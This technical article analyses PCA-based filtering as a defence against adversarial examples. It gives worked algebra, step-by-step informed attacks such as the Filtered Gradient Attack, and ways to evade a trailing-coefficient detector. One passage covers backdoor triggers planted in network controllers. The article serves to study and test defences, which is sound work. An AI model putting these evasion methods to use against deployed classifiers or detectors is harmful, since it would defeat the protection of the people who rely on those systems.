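With $\gamma=1$, the penalty for a given weight is a hundred times as large on a component with a hundredth of the variance. Anti-whitening therefore discourages the large trailing weights described in the $1/\sqrt\lambda$ argument, but allows them where they help enough to outweigh the penalty.

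Tanay and Griffin tested the opposite transformation by whitening the 3s and 7s before training an SVM, which almost eliminated the penalty on trailing weights. The SVM did slightly better on clean test digits, with an error of 1.5%, but its adversarial examples were only about $10^{-18}$ away from the originals in pixel distance. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening amplified these components until they dominated the weight vector. Tanay and Griffin note that a minimum variance threshold would prevent this extreme case. Still, the experiment shows that a classifier can be accurate on natural images and have almost no robustness if preprocessing removes most of the penalty on using trailing components.

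Anti-whitening, unlike the filter, is reversible because it sets no coefficient to zero. An attacker can still perturb an image in every direction, though perturbations along trailing components have less effect. The benefit of anti-whitening also depends on how the classifier is trained. An unregularised linear classifier could learn larger weights that undo the transformation, but no weights can recover a coefficient that the filter has deleted.

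### Results against the unaware attacker

The clearest result is for a linear SVM on MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues computed perturbations of size 1.0 against the undefended SVM, and all of them succeeded. When they submitted the same perturbed digits to an SVM retrained on the 80 leading components, the success rate fell to 3.4%. Those 80 components are about a tenth of the total. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 components are needed to reach 90% of the variance on MNIST, so 80 hold slightly less.

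Keeping fewer components does not always help. With $k=30$ the success rate was 4.4%, slightly higher than with $k=80$. A smaller $k$ deletes more of the perturbation, but also information that the classifier could have used to tell the digits apart. A small perturbation can then push an image already close to the new boundary across it. This probably explains the rise, though a difference of one percentage point is too small to support much of a conclusion about the best value of $k$.

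The SVM experiment does not show how much of the drop from 100% to 3.4% is due to the filter and how much to the retrained weights. In a more informative experiment, the attacker made perturbations of size 1.5 against one fully connected neural network and submitted them to a different one. Without a filter, 51.2% succeeded, so almost half failed simply because they were made for the wrong network. With a filter at $k=40$ in front of the second network, 13.2% succeeded.

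The fall from 51.2% to 13.2% is therefore a better estimate of what the filter adds, because the attacker has the wrong network in both cases. The filter removes roughly three quarters of the successful attacks, a large effect, but much smaller than the SVM figures suggest. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, since they differ in classifier type, perturbation size and $k$.

The defence reduces clean accuracy only slightly, but the paper reports the size of the loss inconsistently. For the SVM with $k=80$, the loss is 0.88 percentage points in one table, 0.22% in another and 1.2% in the text. Treating some of these as relative losses doesn't reconcile them. A relative loss of 1.2% would equal 0.88 points only if the SVM's accuracy had been about 73%, far below what a linear classifier normally reaches on MNIST, and a relative loss of 0.22% can never exceed 0.22 points. The figure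 of 0.88 is the safest to use, but by any of the three, the filter causes at most about one extra error per hundred digits.

### The attacker was aiming at a different model

All these success rates measure how often one perturbation works, and that perturbation was the best choice only for the undefended classifier. If it fails against the filtered system, the image may still be close to the new boundary in some other direction. The 3.4% success rate therefore means that the old attack no longer works on most digits, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find a new one.

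Even an attacker who keeps the old direction can do better by increasing the perturbation's size $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier, the change in the score is proportional to $\epsilon$, so if the filter lets through a tenth of the original effect, a perturbation ten times as large restores it. A person may notice a perturbation that large, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. But the success rate at a single size doesn't show how quickly it would rise at larger ones.

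This kind of test can be misleading, as other defences show. Carlini and Wagner examined a defence by Grosse and colleagues that retrains a network with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the attacks by an unaware attacker, about as good as the PCA filter's result. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

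In another test, an attacker with limited knowledge trained a similar network with the same defence on half of the data, attacked it, and used the resulting adversarial inputs against a network trained on the other half. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time with an average perturbation size of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had the defence.

A PCA filter would be even easier to copy in this way because its leading components are a property of the data. An attacker with a similar set of digits can compute nearly the same components without seeing the defender's. For Carlini and Wagner, failing against an unaware attacker rules out a defence, but passing does not show whether an attacker who knows about the filter can find a small perturbation within the components it keeps. Bhagoji and colleagues tested that case separately.

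## The attack that changes only the components the filter keeps

An attacker who knows about the filter has no reason to waste any of the perturbation on directions that the filter deletes. Because the filter is a projection around the mean image, adding a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ gives

$$F(x+\delta)=m+P(x+\delta-m)=F(x)+P\delta .$$

The classifier receives the filtered clean image plus $P\delta$, the part of the perturbation that survives the projection. Suppose the attacker builds $\delta$ from the $k$ leading components only, so that $\delta=Va$ for some list $a$ of $k$ numbers. Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

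$$P\delta=VV^\top Va=Va=\delta ,\qquad F(x+\delta)=F(x)+\delta .$$

The filter leaves the perturbation unchanged, as it did with $(0.1,0.1)$ in the two-pixel example. A linear filter cannot avoid this, because it has to preserve the differences between natural images along the leading components for the classifier to use them, and it then preserves the same differences when an attacker adds them.

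The limit also appears outside image classification. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies mobile network controllers whose input is 160 numbers of recent radio measurements. A malicious supplier has trained a backdoor into the controller, which takes harmful actions when the measurements contain a hidden pattern called the trigger. The defence projects the measurements onto 20 leading components estimated from clean data. When the researchers confined the triggers to the discarded directions, the projection restored all of the lost performance for four kinds of backdoor. Without that restriction, the amount restored depended on how much of each trigger lay outside the retained subspace.

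| Backdoor | Length of the trigger's outside part, as a share of its total length | Lost performance restored |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

The parts of a trigger inside and outside the subspace are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem a trigger with 67.4% of its length outside still has about 74% inside. These triggers are fixed patterns that the controller learned during training, and nobody optimised them against the projection. A trigger optimised that way would lie entirely inside the subspace.

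### Gradient attacks enter the subspace unasked

The informed attacker does not need a new algorithm. Let $J$ be the network's loss as a function of the image it receives, so that the loss of the whole system is $L(x)=J(F(x))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla L(x)=P^\top\,\nabla J(F(x))=P\,\nabla J(F(x)),$$

where the second step uses the symmetry of $P$. Anything multiplied by $P$ lies in the retained subspace, so the gradient does too. If the classifier receives only the $k$ coefficients, the gradient is $V$ times the gradient with respect to those coefficients, which is again a weighted sum of leading components.

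The attacker can therefore treat the filter as the first layer of the network and run an ordinary attack on the result. Bhagoji and colleagues did this to their own defence. They added the transformation to their neural networks as a linear layer after the input, and for linear SVMs they replaced each weight vector $w$ with $B^\top w$, where $B$ is the matrix of the transformation. The method still works on recent versions of the defence. In white-box attacks by Steunou and colleagues, the accuracy of a PCA-based MNIST classifier dropped to near chance once each pixel could change by up to 0.2.

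An attack that takes many gradient steps also stays in the retained subspace, because any sum of vectors in a subspace lies in that subspace. The L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 adds a penalty on $\|\delta\|_2^2$, whose gradient, $2\delta$, is parallel to the perturbation. Plain gradient descent from $\delta=0$ would therefore never leave the retained subspace. In practice they use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each pixel separately and can push the perturbation out, but the penalty then shrinks the outside part because it does nothing for the attack. Projected gradient descent often starts from a random point near the image, and most of that random offset lies outside the subspace. With plain gradient steps, the outside part remains and contributes nothing to the attack unless the attacker projects the starting point onto the subspace.

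Anti-whitening has a similar but weaker effect on the attack. By the chain rule, it multiplies the gradient's part along the $j$-th component by $\lambda_j^{\gamma/2}$, so the attack relies more on the leading components without dropping the others.

### Why the smallest perturbation lies there too

Suppose some perturbation $\delta$ changes the filtered system's answer. Split it into the part inside the subspace, $P\delta$, and the part outside, $\delta-P\delta$. The filter returns the same image for $x+\delta$ and for $x+P\delta$, so the inside part alone changes the answer in the same way. The two parts are at right angles, which gives

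$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\|P\delta\|_2^2+\|\delta-P\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The filter removes any part of a perturbation outside the leading components, so that part adds length without any effect. The smallest L2 perturbation that defeats a PCA filter therefore always lies entirely in the leading components. Because multiplying by $V$ preserves length, the size of this perturbation equals the length of the shortest vector $a$ for which the classifier labels $z+a$ differently from $z$, where $z$ holds the $k$ coefficients of the clean image. This length is the classifier's own distance to its decision boundary in $k$ dimensions.

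This argument is specific to the L2 norm. If the limit is on the change to each pixel, the attacker can do better with a perturbation that lies partly outside the subspace. Suppose the filter keeps one component of a two-pixel image, $(0.6,0.8)$, and the attacker wants to raise its coefficient by 0.1. A perturbation inside the subspace must be $(0.06,0.08)$, which changes one pixel by 0.08. Adding about $(0.071,0.071)$ raises the coefficient by the same amount, since $1.4\times0.071$ is about 0.1, and changes no pixel by more than 0.071. The L2 norm rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.101.

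The argument also leaves out the legal range of pixel values. If $x+P\delta$ has a pixel below 0 or above 1, the attacker may need to change components the filter removes to bring that pixel back into range.

### The Filtered Gradient Attack

Shaham and colleagues derived their version of the attack for any orthonormal set of axes, which may be principal components, the waves of a Fourier transform or wavelets. They divide the axes into a retained group $D_r$ and a filtered group $D_f$, and write the image as

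$$x=D_r z_r+D_f z_f .$$

The attacker may change only $z_r$. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_r$ as $D_r^\top\nabla J(x)$, a list with one entry for each retained axis. Multiplying by $D_r$ turns this list back into an image-sized perturbation,

$$D_rD_r^\top\,\nabla J(x),$$

which for principal components is $P\,\nabla J(x)$. Shaham and colleagues call this the Filtered Gradient Attack, because it puts the gradient through the defender's own filter. They combined it with the fast gradient sign attack:

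1. Run the original image $x$ through the network and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$.
3. Filter the gradient.
4. Take the sign of each entry, multiply by $\epsilon$, add the result to $x$, and clip every pixel to its legal range.

The Filtered Gradient Attack uses $P\,\nabla J(x)$, computed at the unfiltered image $x$. The exact chain rule gives $P\,\nabla J(F(x))$, because the defended network receives $F(x)$. The two gradients are identical for a linear classifier, whose score has the same gradient everywhere. For a deep network, they differ more as the filter changes the image more.

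Shaham and colleagues also ran a second informed attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which Athalye and colleagues had proposed for filters whose derivative is unknown or useless. The attack runs the filtered image through the network but treats the filter's derivative as the identity, because a good filter returns nearly the same image. It therefore computes the gradient at the right point, $F(x)$, but omits the projection. This approximation is unnecessary for a PCA filter, whose derivative is just the matrix $P$.

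An attacker with a fixed L2 budget can raise the loss more by projecting the gradient onto the retained subspace before taking a step. Let $g=\nabla J(F(x))$. A small step of length $\epsilon$ along $g$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|Pg\|_2^2/\|g\|_2$, because the filter deletes part of the step. A step of the same length along $Pg$ raises it by about $\epsilon\|Pg\|_2$. If only a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies in the retained subspace, the projected step raises the loss about twice as much.

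### Attackers who do not know the cutoff

The first 40 principal components are also among the first 80, so a perturbation built from the first 40 passes through any PCA filter that keeps 40 or more components and is fitted to the same data. An attacker who does not know the defender's $k$ can guess low, but will need a larger perturbation because fewer directions are available.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) applies a similar strategy to spatial frequencies. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves and, like PCA, provides an orthonormal set of axes. As in the method of Shaham and colleagues, the attacker transforms the ordinary gradient, drops some of the coefficients, in this case the high-frequency ones, and descends in the rest. The paper focuses mainly on attackers who cannot compute gradients. The boundary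 attack, for example, starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original by trying random noise and checking whether the label stays wrong. Drawing the noise only from low frequencies cut the median number of queries against an undefended ImageNet network from 4,020 to 1,128.

The difference was larger when a filter preceded the network. Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression and a reduction of colour depth to 3 bits, and the ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reached an average L2 norm of roughly 12 without information about which transformation the defender had applied. That norm is several times larger than attacks with gradient access need on the same kind of network. Neither defence is a linear projection, so the algebra above does not apply exactly, but both largely preserve smooth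 changes to an image.

### How sign steps and clipping leak out of the subspace

The filtered gradient $Pg$ lies in the retained subspace, but its sign generally does not. If the filter keeps only the component $(0.6,0.8)$, every filtered gradient is a multiple of $(0.6,0.8)$, and the sign of a positive multiple is $(1,1)$. This vector has a coefficient of 1.4 along the retained component and 0.2 along the discarded one, so 2% of its squared length lies outside the retained subspace.

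The leak can be much larger in a real image. If the entries of $Pg$ are roughly normally distributed around zero, about 64% ($2/\pi$) of the sign vector's squared length lies along $Pg$, and up to 36% may lie outside the subspace. The sign step discards the sizes of the entries, which kept $Pg$ in the subspace.

A worse problem on MNIST is that the sign step can make the attack disturb the border pixels, where most of the last components lie, even though the attacker has filtered the gradient. Natural digits do not vary at these pixels, so the leading components are almost exactly zero there and the filtered gradient is tiny. Unless the gradient is exactly zero, the sign step turns it into a change of the full $\epsilon$, and even a rounding error in the computed components is enough to cause this.

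Clipping has a similar effect. For the two-pixel filter that keeps $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, suppose the image is $(0.95,0.5)$ and the attacker adds $(0.1,0.1)$, which lies entirely in the retained subspace. The first pixel cannot exceed 1, so the actual change is $(0.05,0.1)$. Clipping therefore weakens the attack, reducing the coefficient along the retained component from 0.141 to 0.106, and moves part of it outside the subspace, with a coefficient of size 0.035 along the discarded component.

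A PCA filter deletes the part of the perturbation outside the kept components, so that part doesn't weaken the attack. Under a limit on each pixel, the sign step is the right choice for the same reason as in the ordinary fast gradient sign attack, with $Pg$ as the gradient. However, a detector may catch the attack because of the outside part. In the earlier example, natural images had a standard deviation of 0.01 along the discarded component, so a shift of 0.035 is 3.5 standard deviations.

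One way for an attacker to avoid the trailing components altogether is to project the finished perturbation onto the leading ones. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* does the equivalent for frequencies, applying the frequency mask both during the optimisation and after it. Masking during the optimisation keeps any leaked part from affecting the loss, and the final masking removes it. The final projection may break the limit on pixel changes. For example, projecting $(0.071,0.071)$ onto $(0.6,0.8)$ gives $(0.06,0.08)$, which raises the largest change from 0.071 to 0.08. If this exceeds the limit, the attacker has to shrink the whole perturbation.

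The other option is to optimise the coefficients $a$ directly while keeping every pixel of $x+Va$ between 0 and 1. The perturbation $Va$ then always lies in the subspace. On MNIST the pixel constraint is hard to satisfy, because most pixels are exactly 0 and $Va$ must not be negative at any of them. With few components, there may be no small perturbation that satisfies it exactly.

### Evading a detector of trailing coefficients

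For a perturbation in the first $k$ components, the coefficients beyond the $k$-th do not change:

$$c_j(x+\delta)=v_j^\top(x+\delta-m)=c_j(x)+v_j^\top\delta=c_j(x)\qquad\text{for } j>k,$$

because $\delta$ is a sum of components at right angles to $v_j$. The detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel computes its score from the trailing coefficients alone. If $k$ is smaller than the index at which the detector starts, the score is therefore the same before and after the attack. The detector flags the adversarial image only if it would also have flagged the original. Over a whole set of images, the scores of the clean and adversarial versions have the same distribution, which means an AUROC of exactly 50%.

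This argument holds for perturbations of any size and for any statistic computed from the trailing coefficients. A neural network trained to spot adversarial images from those coefficients would do no better, because they are the same for the clean and adversarial versions of an image.

The detector also lets the attacker change far more components than a typical filter does. The attacker can change 699 of the 784 components on MNIST, 2,499 of 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and 9,999 of 12,288 on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker could also change the trailing coefficients, as long as their variance stayed ordinary, because the detector checks only their variance.

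Carlini and Wagner used the same reasoning to evade the detector in 2017, and noted that a defence that restricts the attacker to the leading components is strictly stronger than one that checks the trailing components. They do not discuss how they kept the pixels in range without changing the trailing components, a problem that matters most for small $k$ on MNIST.

Hendrycks and Gimpel failed to evade their own detector, probably because their search moved every pixel. The penalty they added to the loss is defined only when an image's trailing variance is within one standard deviation of the clean average. A step of 1/255 at the border pixels of an MNIST digit can move a trailing coefficient by more than a hundred billion times its standard deviation, so the search would leave that range at once. The condition was also stricter than an attacker needs, since about a third of clean images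 fall outside the range if their variances are roughly normally distributed.

A defender might combine the two defences, projecting the image and also rejecting it if its discarded coefficients look abnormal. An informed attacker still needs no larger a perturbation in the L2 norm, as long as the limits on pixel values do not constrain it. The smallest perturbation that defeats the filter already lies in the retained subspace, so it does not change the discarded coefficients.

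Uddin and colleagues tested such a combination on their radio measurements. Their detector computes the length of the part that the projection removes. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 when the triggers lay in the discarded directions, but only 0.52 to 0.62 for the three triggers with a large part in the retained subspace. Those triggers also had a part outside that subspace, yet in some cases the removed part was shorter for triggered measurements than for clean ones. This can happen when the trigger's outside part cancels some of the measurement's own. A small neural network using ratios and other features of the raw measurements separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly, so a detector not limited to the discarded directions could find the triggers. But nobody had designed the triggers to evade that network, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who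 knew about it.

### An example with three components

A small linear classifier makes the differences between these attacks concrete. It reads three coefficients, with weights of $(1,1,10)$ and no constant term. Suppose the coefficients have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.1 in natural data, so the weights follow the $1/\sqrt\lambda$ rule. The input is $(2,1,0.1)$, and its score is

$$1\times2+1\times1+10\times0.1=4 .$$

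The classifier gives one answer for positive scores and the other for negative ones. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+100}=10.1$, so the distance to the boundary is $4/10.1=0.396$. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to 0 is $(-0.039,-0.039,-0.392)$, and a slightly longer one in the same direction changes the classifier's answer. About 98% of the perturbation's squared length is in the third component. The perturbation moves the third coefficient from 0.1 to $-0.292$, or from one standard deviation above the mean to almost three below.

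Now the defender drops the third component and leaves the other two weights unchanged. The clean input scores $2+1=3$. The old perturbation lowers this by only 0.078, to 2.92, so the attack fails. To change the answer while keeping the old direction, an attacker would have to make the perturbation 38 times as long, for a length of about 15.1.

An attacker who knows about the filter can succeed with a much smaller perturbation by changing only the two coefficients it keeps. Their weight vector $(1,1)$ has length 1.41, so the distance to the boundary is $3/1.41=2.12$. The perturbation $(-1.5,-1.5,0)$ turns the input into $(0.5,-0.5,0.1)$, whose filtered score is 0, and a slightly larger perturbation in the same direction changes the classification. The filter therefore makes the required perturbation about 5.4 times as long but does not prevent the attack. A test that only enlarged the old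 perturbation would have put the required length at 15.1, about seven times too high.

If the defender keeps only the third component instead, the score is $10\times0.1=1$ and the weight has length 10, so the distance is 0.1. The attacker needs a perturbation about a quarter the size of the one that worked against the undefended classifier.

| Coefficients the classifier reads | Score | Length of weight vector | Distance to the boundary |
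|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 10.1 | 0.396 |
| First and second | 3 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Third only | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

In each case the attacker perturbs whatever the classifier reads. Dropping the third component helps only because the classifier had put a large weight on it and got little of its score from it. In general, if the classifier keeps a set $K$ of coefficients, the distance is

$$\frac{\left|b+\sum_{j\in K}a_jc_j\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\in K}a_j^2}} .$$

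Dropping a component changes both the numerator and the denominator of the distance, so a filter can also move an input closer to the boundary. For the input $(0.1,0.1,0.2)$, the full classifier gives a score of 2.2 and a distance of 0.218. The third component contributes 2.0 of that score, so removing it lowers the score to 0.2 and the distance to 0.141.

Suppose instead that the classifier uses all three coefficients of the original input, and a detector rejects any input with an abnormal third coefficient. The attacker leaves the third coefficient at 0.1 and has to bring the score down from 4 using the other two. This takes the perturbation $(-2,-2,0)$, which has length 2.83. The filter can be defeated with a length of only 2.12, because it removes the third coefficient, which here still adds 1 to the score. The same perturbation would also defeat the filter, giving a filtered score of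 $-1$.

### What the algebra does not settle

A leading-component attack always exists unless the filtered classifier gives every input the same label. The attacker can take any image $x'$ that the system labels differently and add $P(x'-x)$ to $x$, and the filter then returns exactly $F(x')$. But the result may look like a blend of two digits, and a perturbation that large is no longer adversarial in the usual sense. The important quantity is the size of the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changes the label, which depends on the classifier.

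If the filter leaves an image unchanged and the defender does not retrain the network, the smallest perturbation that fools the filtered system is at least as large as the smallest one that fools the original, because the attacker can use only the directions the filter keeps. For small perturbations, this minimum size grows by a factor of about $\|g\|_2/\|Pg\|_2$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the gap between the scores of the two classes. If this gradient were spread evenly over all $d$ directions, the factor would be $\sqrt{d/k}$. On MNIST, that would be 5.6 for 25 components, 3.1 for 80 and 1.5 for 331.

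Assuming that the network's sensitivity is spread evenly across directions probably overestimates how much the filter helps. Guo and colleagues restricted the Carlini-Wagner attack on an undefended ImageNet network to the lowest frequencies, leaving 2,352 of 150,528 directions, or 1 in 64. An even spread would predict perturbations eight times as long. The attack still succeeded every time, and its perturbations were only about 1.6 times as long, with an L2 norm of about 3.2 compared with 2.0 without the restriction, calculated from the average squared error per pixel. With 588 directions, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of the images with perturbations about 2.4 times the unrestricted length, where an even spread would predict 16. Low frequencies are not the same as leading components, but if the network is similarly sensitive to both, a PCA filter on photographs would force attackers to lengthen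 their perturbations far less than an even spread predicts.

Retraining makes the gain even harder to predict. A classifier trained on filtered images has different weights, and the algebra does not determine whether its boundary lies closer to the data or further away. For fully connected networks on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured a gain of at most about threefold. Bhagoji and colleagues do not claim to prevent the attack. They say they aim only to push adversarial examples further from the original inputs, not to make them hard to compute, and that successful attacks on their defended classifiers therefore do not count against the defense.

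## How much protection is left against an attacker who knows the filter

An attacker who knows the filter can confine the perturbation to the retained subspace, so the remaining protection is how much longer that perturbation must be than one that fools the unfiltered model. For linear classifiers, a short formula gives this increase exactly. For neural networks there are only experiments, and researchers drew opposite conclusions from their fairly similar numbers.

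### The gain for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weight vector $a$ and score $s(x)$ has a distance to the boundary of $|s(x)|/\|a\|_2$. Suppose the defender trains a new linear classifier on the $k$ leading coefficients, with weights $u$ and score $s_F(x)$. Its distance is $|s_F(x)|/\|u\|_2$, so the filter multiplies the distance by

$$G(x)=\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|u\|_2}\cdot\frac{|s_F(x)|}{|s(x)|}.$$

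The filter increases protection by shortening the weight vector and reduces it by shrinking the score. If the defender halves every weight and the constant term, for example, the score also halves and the boundary stays where it was, so the shorter weights give no extra protection.

Without retraining, the formula depends on only two quantities. Let $q$ be the share of the weight vector's squared length that lies in the deleted components, and $r$ the share of the score that comes from them. Then, as long as the filter does not reverse the sign of the score,

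$$G=\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{1-q}} .$$

In the three-coefficient example, the deleted component held 98% of the squared length, so $\sqrt{1-q}$ is 0.14. The input $(2,1,0.1)$ got a quarter of its score from that component, so its distance grew by a factor of $0.75/0.14$, or about 5.4. The input $(0.1,0.1,0.2)$ got 91% of its score from the same component, so its distance shrank to about 0.65 of its original value.

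The gain grows slowly with $q$ until the trailing components hold nearly all of the weight vector's squared length. If the deleted components hold half of it and contribute nothing to the score, the attacker needs a perturbation 1.4 times as long as without the filter. For a fivefold gain, the deleted components must hold 96%.

With more than two classes, the attacker heads for the nearest rival. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2017), in *Dimensionality Reduction as a Defense against Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Classifiers*, an early draft of *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, compute the distance for an image of true class $t$ as

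$$\min_{j\ne t}\frac{|g_t(x)-g_j(x)|}{\|w_t-w_j\|_2},$$

where $g_j$ is the score for class $j$ and $w_j$ its weight vector. The filter changes the ratio for each rival by a different amount. A digit 4 whose nearest rival was 9 may afterwards have 6 as its nearest rival, and the gain is then smaller than the improvement against 9 alone.

This formula ignores the legal range of pixel values, but that range can only make the attacker's task harder. No perturbation shorter than the length the formula gives can therefore change the answer, a guarantee researchers call a certificate. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the robustness that Bhagoji and colleagues gained from the projection as empirical, not certified. That is fair for their neural networks, because a successful attack shows only that the shortest perturbation that changes the answer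 is at most as long as the one used. For their linear classifiers, the formula gives a certificate.

The same paper mentions that projections like the PCA filter preserve robustness guarantees. If a classifier of the $k$ coefficients provably resists every change to them up to some L2 length, the whole system resists every change to the image up to the same length, because $V^\top\delta$ is never longer than $\delta$.

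### When the limit is on each pixel

The L2 formula doesn't carry over to an attacker who may change each pixel by a limited amount. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) treats the general case of a linear model with weights $\beta$ that reads the input through a matrix $S$. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move the model's output by at most

$$\epsilon\,\|S^\top\beta\|_* ,$$

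where the star marks the dual norm. The dual of the L2 norm is the L2 norm itself, and the dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. For a PCA filter $S$ is $V^\top$, so the distance in the L-infinity norm is $|s_F(x)|/\|Vu\|_1$. Multiplying by $V$ preserves the L2 norm of the weights, but it can raise or lower their L1 norm.

A PCA filter can make a classifier harder to attack under the L2 norm but easier under the L-infinity norm, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose every natural image is a multiple of $(0.6,0.8)$, the filter keeps that component, and the classifier's weights are $(0,1)$, so its score depends only on the second pixel. With the filter in front, the effective weights are the projection of $(0,1)$, which is $(0.48,0.64)$. The score of every natural image stays the same. The L2 norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.8, so the L2 distance to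 the decision boundary grows by 25%. But the attacker can now change the score through both pixels instead of one. The L1 norm of the weights rises from 1 to 1.12, so the L-infinity distance shrinks by about 11%.

*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that a linear classifier's robustness to L-infinity attacks improves or stays the same if the projection does not increase the effective sparsity of its weights. Effective sparsity is roughly the number of entries that account for most of the weight vector's size. In the two-pixel case it rises from 1 to about 2, so the condition fails.

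*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves a related result for any classifier, linear or not. If the data lie exactly in a lower-dimensional space, making the classifier ignore every other direction doesn't raise its robust risk, which is its error rate against an attacker with a fixed budget. For the L2 norm this holds whichever way the space is oriented. For L-infinity it holds only when the data fill some of the pixels and leave the others at zero, which is nearly true of the blank border on MNIST. Under these conditions the filter can't make a classifier less robust, but the theorem doesn't establish how much it helps.

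### Linear classifiers on digits and on smartphone data

Bhagoji and colleagues ran the optimal attack on linear SVMs with and without the filter. This attack finds the nearest boundary exactly, so its success rate at perturbation size $\epsilon$ is the share of correctly classified test inputs that lie within $\epsilon$ of a boundary.

On MNIST at size 0.5, the attack succeeded on 99.04% of the digits without a filter and on 19.75% with a filter at $k=80$. The draft gives the same figure for $k=70$. It calls this an 80.25% decrease, which is 100 minus 19.75, but the actual drop is 79.29 percentage points. Elsewhere, the draft gives the success rate without a filter at this size as 92.77%, so differences of a few points mean little.

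The attack's success rate depends heavily on the perturbation size. At size 0.5, the filter cuts the success rate to about a fifth. At size 1.3, the attack succeeded on every digit without the filter and on about 77% with it, at $k=70$. The perturbation size needed to reach a given success rate is a steadier measure, because it compares the attacks over the whole range of sizes. The last column of the table divides the size needed with the filter by the size needed without it.

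| Classifier and attack | $k$ | Success rate | Size without filter | Size with filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, MNIST, optimal | 50 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.95 | 5.9 |
| Linear SVM, MNIST, optimal | 40 | 98% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Linear SVM, activity data, optimal | 70 | 90% | 0.65 | 0.876 | 1.3 |
| Linear SVM, activity data, optimal | 30 | 90% | 0.65 | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, fast gradient (L2) | 30 | 90% | 1.43 | 2.45 | 1.7 |
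| Fully connected, MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 90% | 1.5 | 2.16 | 1.4 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, fast gradient sign (L-infinity) | 50 | 90% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.25 |

On MNIST, the filter makes the perturbation needed to fool the linear SVM about five times longer, both at the median and near the far end of the distribution, so the improvement doesn't come from a few unusually safe digits. Without the filter, however, a perturbation of length 0.16 was enough to fool the SVM on half of the digits. Spread over 784 pixels, that is only about 1.5 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. With the filter, the median rises to about 9 grey levels per pixel.

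Changing the dataset shrinks the gain much more than changing $k$ does. The activity data consist of 561 measurements from a smartphone's motion sensors, and the classifier distinguishes six activities, such as walking upstairs and sitting. The final version of the paper reports that the perturbation size needed for 90% success rises from 0.65 to 0.93 and calls this a twofold increase, although the factor is 1.4. The mistake may come from the draft, where the filter with $k=30$ raised the size to 1.26, which is close to double. The wording may not have been updated when the numbers changed.

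Clean accuracy also fell more on the activity data, from 96.67% to 94.37% at $k=70$ and to 91.11% at $k=30$, so the near doubling in distance came with more than two and a half times as many errors on ordinary inputs. By the formula, a linear classifier would gain a factor of 1.4 in distance by losing half of its squared weight length without lowering its score. Retraining changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the SVM for activity data relied far less on trailing components than the one for digits.

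### Neural networks

For neural networks, Bhagoji and colleagues had to rely on the attacks they ran, which give upper bounds on the distance. Their main network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. With a filter at $k=40$, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a perturbation of size 2.16 to reach 90% success, compared with 1.5 for the same kind of network without a filter.

The draft used only fast gradient attacks on networks and found a larger gain of 1.7 times, at $k=30$. The weaker attack may have made the defence look stronger than it was, but the two figures are not comparable enough to prove this. On the undefended network, the single-step attack reached 90% success at a perturbation of 1.43, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 1.5, although a stronger attack should need a smaller perturbation. Either the networks differed between versions or the Carlini-Wagner search failed to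 find the nearest examples.

Against the fast gradient sign attack, the filter increased the required change per pixel by only a quarter. At one fixed perturbation size, the attack's success rate fell from 84.21% to 69.20%. The draft gives that size as 1.0, which must be a typo for 0.1, because a change of 0.12 was enough for 90% success. The formula for linear classifiers makes a smaller gain in L-infinity than in L2 plausible, because the filter always reduces the L2 norm of fixed weights but can increase their L1 norm. The two experiments used different values of $k$, so the comparison is only suggestive.

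Bhagoji and colleagues found that a reconstruction filter gave almost no protection to a network with four convolutional layers and 98.91% clean accuracy. They reported "little to no security improvements" in the draft and called the gain "only marginal" in the final version. They suggest that convolutional layers already build in knowledge about images, leaving PCA nothing to add, and that the filter may remove local detail that those layers use.

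### Carlini and Wagner's test

Carlini and Wagner reimplemented the defence with the same fully connected architecture, which has two hidden layers of 100 units. They reasoned that if adversarial examples depend on the trailing components, an attacker who can reach only the first $K$ components should need a much larger perturbation. They trained 26 networks with $K$ between 9 and 784 and attacked each one directly, with full knowledge of the filter. The $K=784$ network removes no components, so it serves as the undefended case.

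The network that kept $K=25$ components was the hardest to attack. Its adversarial examples were on average nearly three times as far from the original digits as those of the $K=784$ network. Keeping fewer than 25 components lowered both accuracy and robustness. This fits what Bhagoji and colleagues found for linear SVMs, where using fewer than 30 components gave essentially no extra robustness and using more than 50 gave very little extra accuracy.

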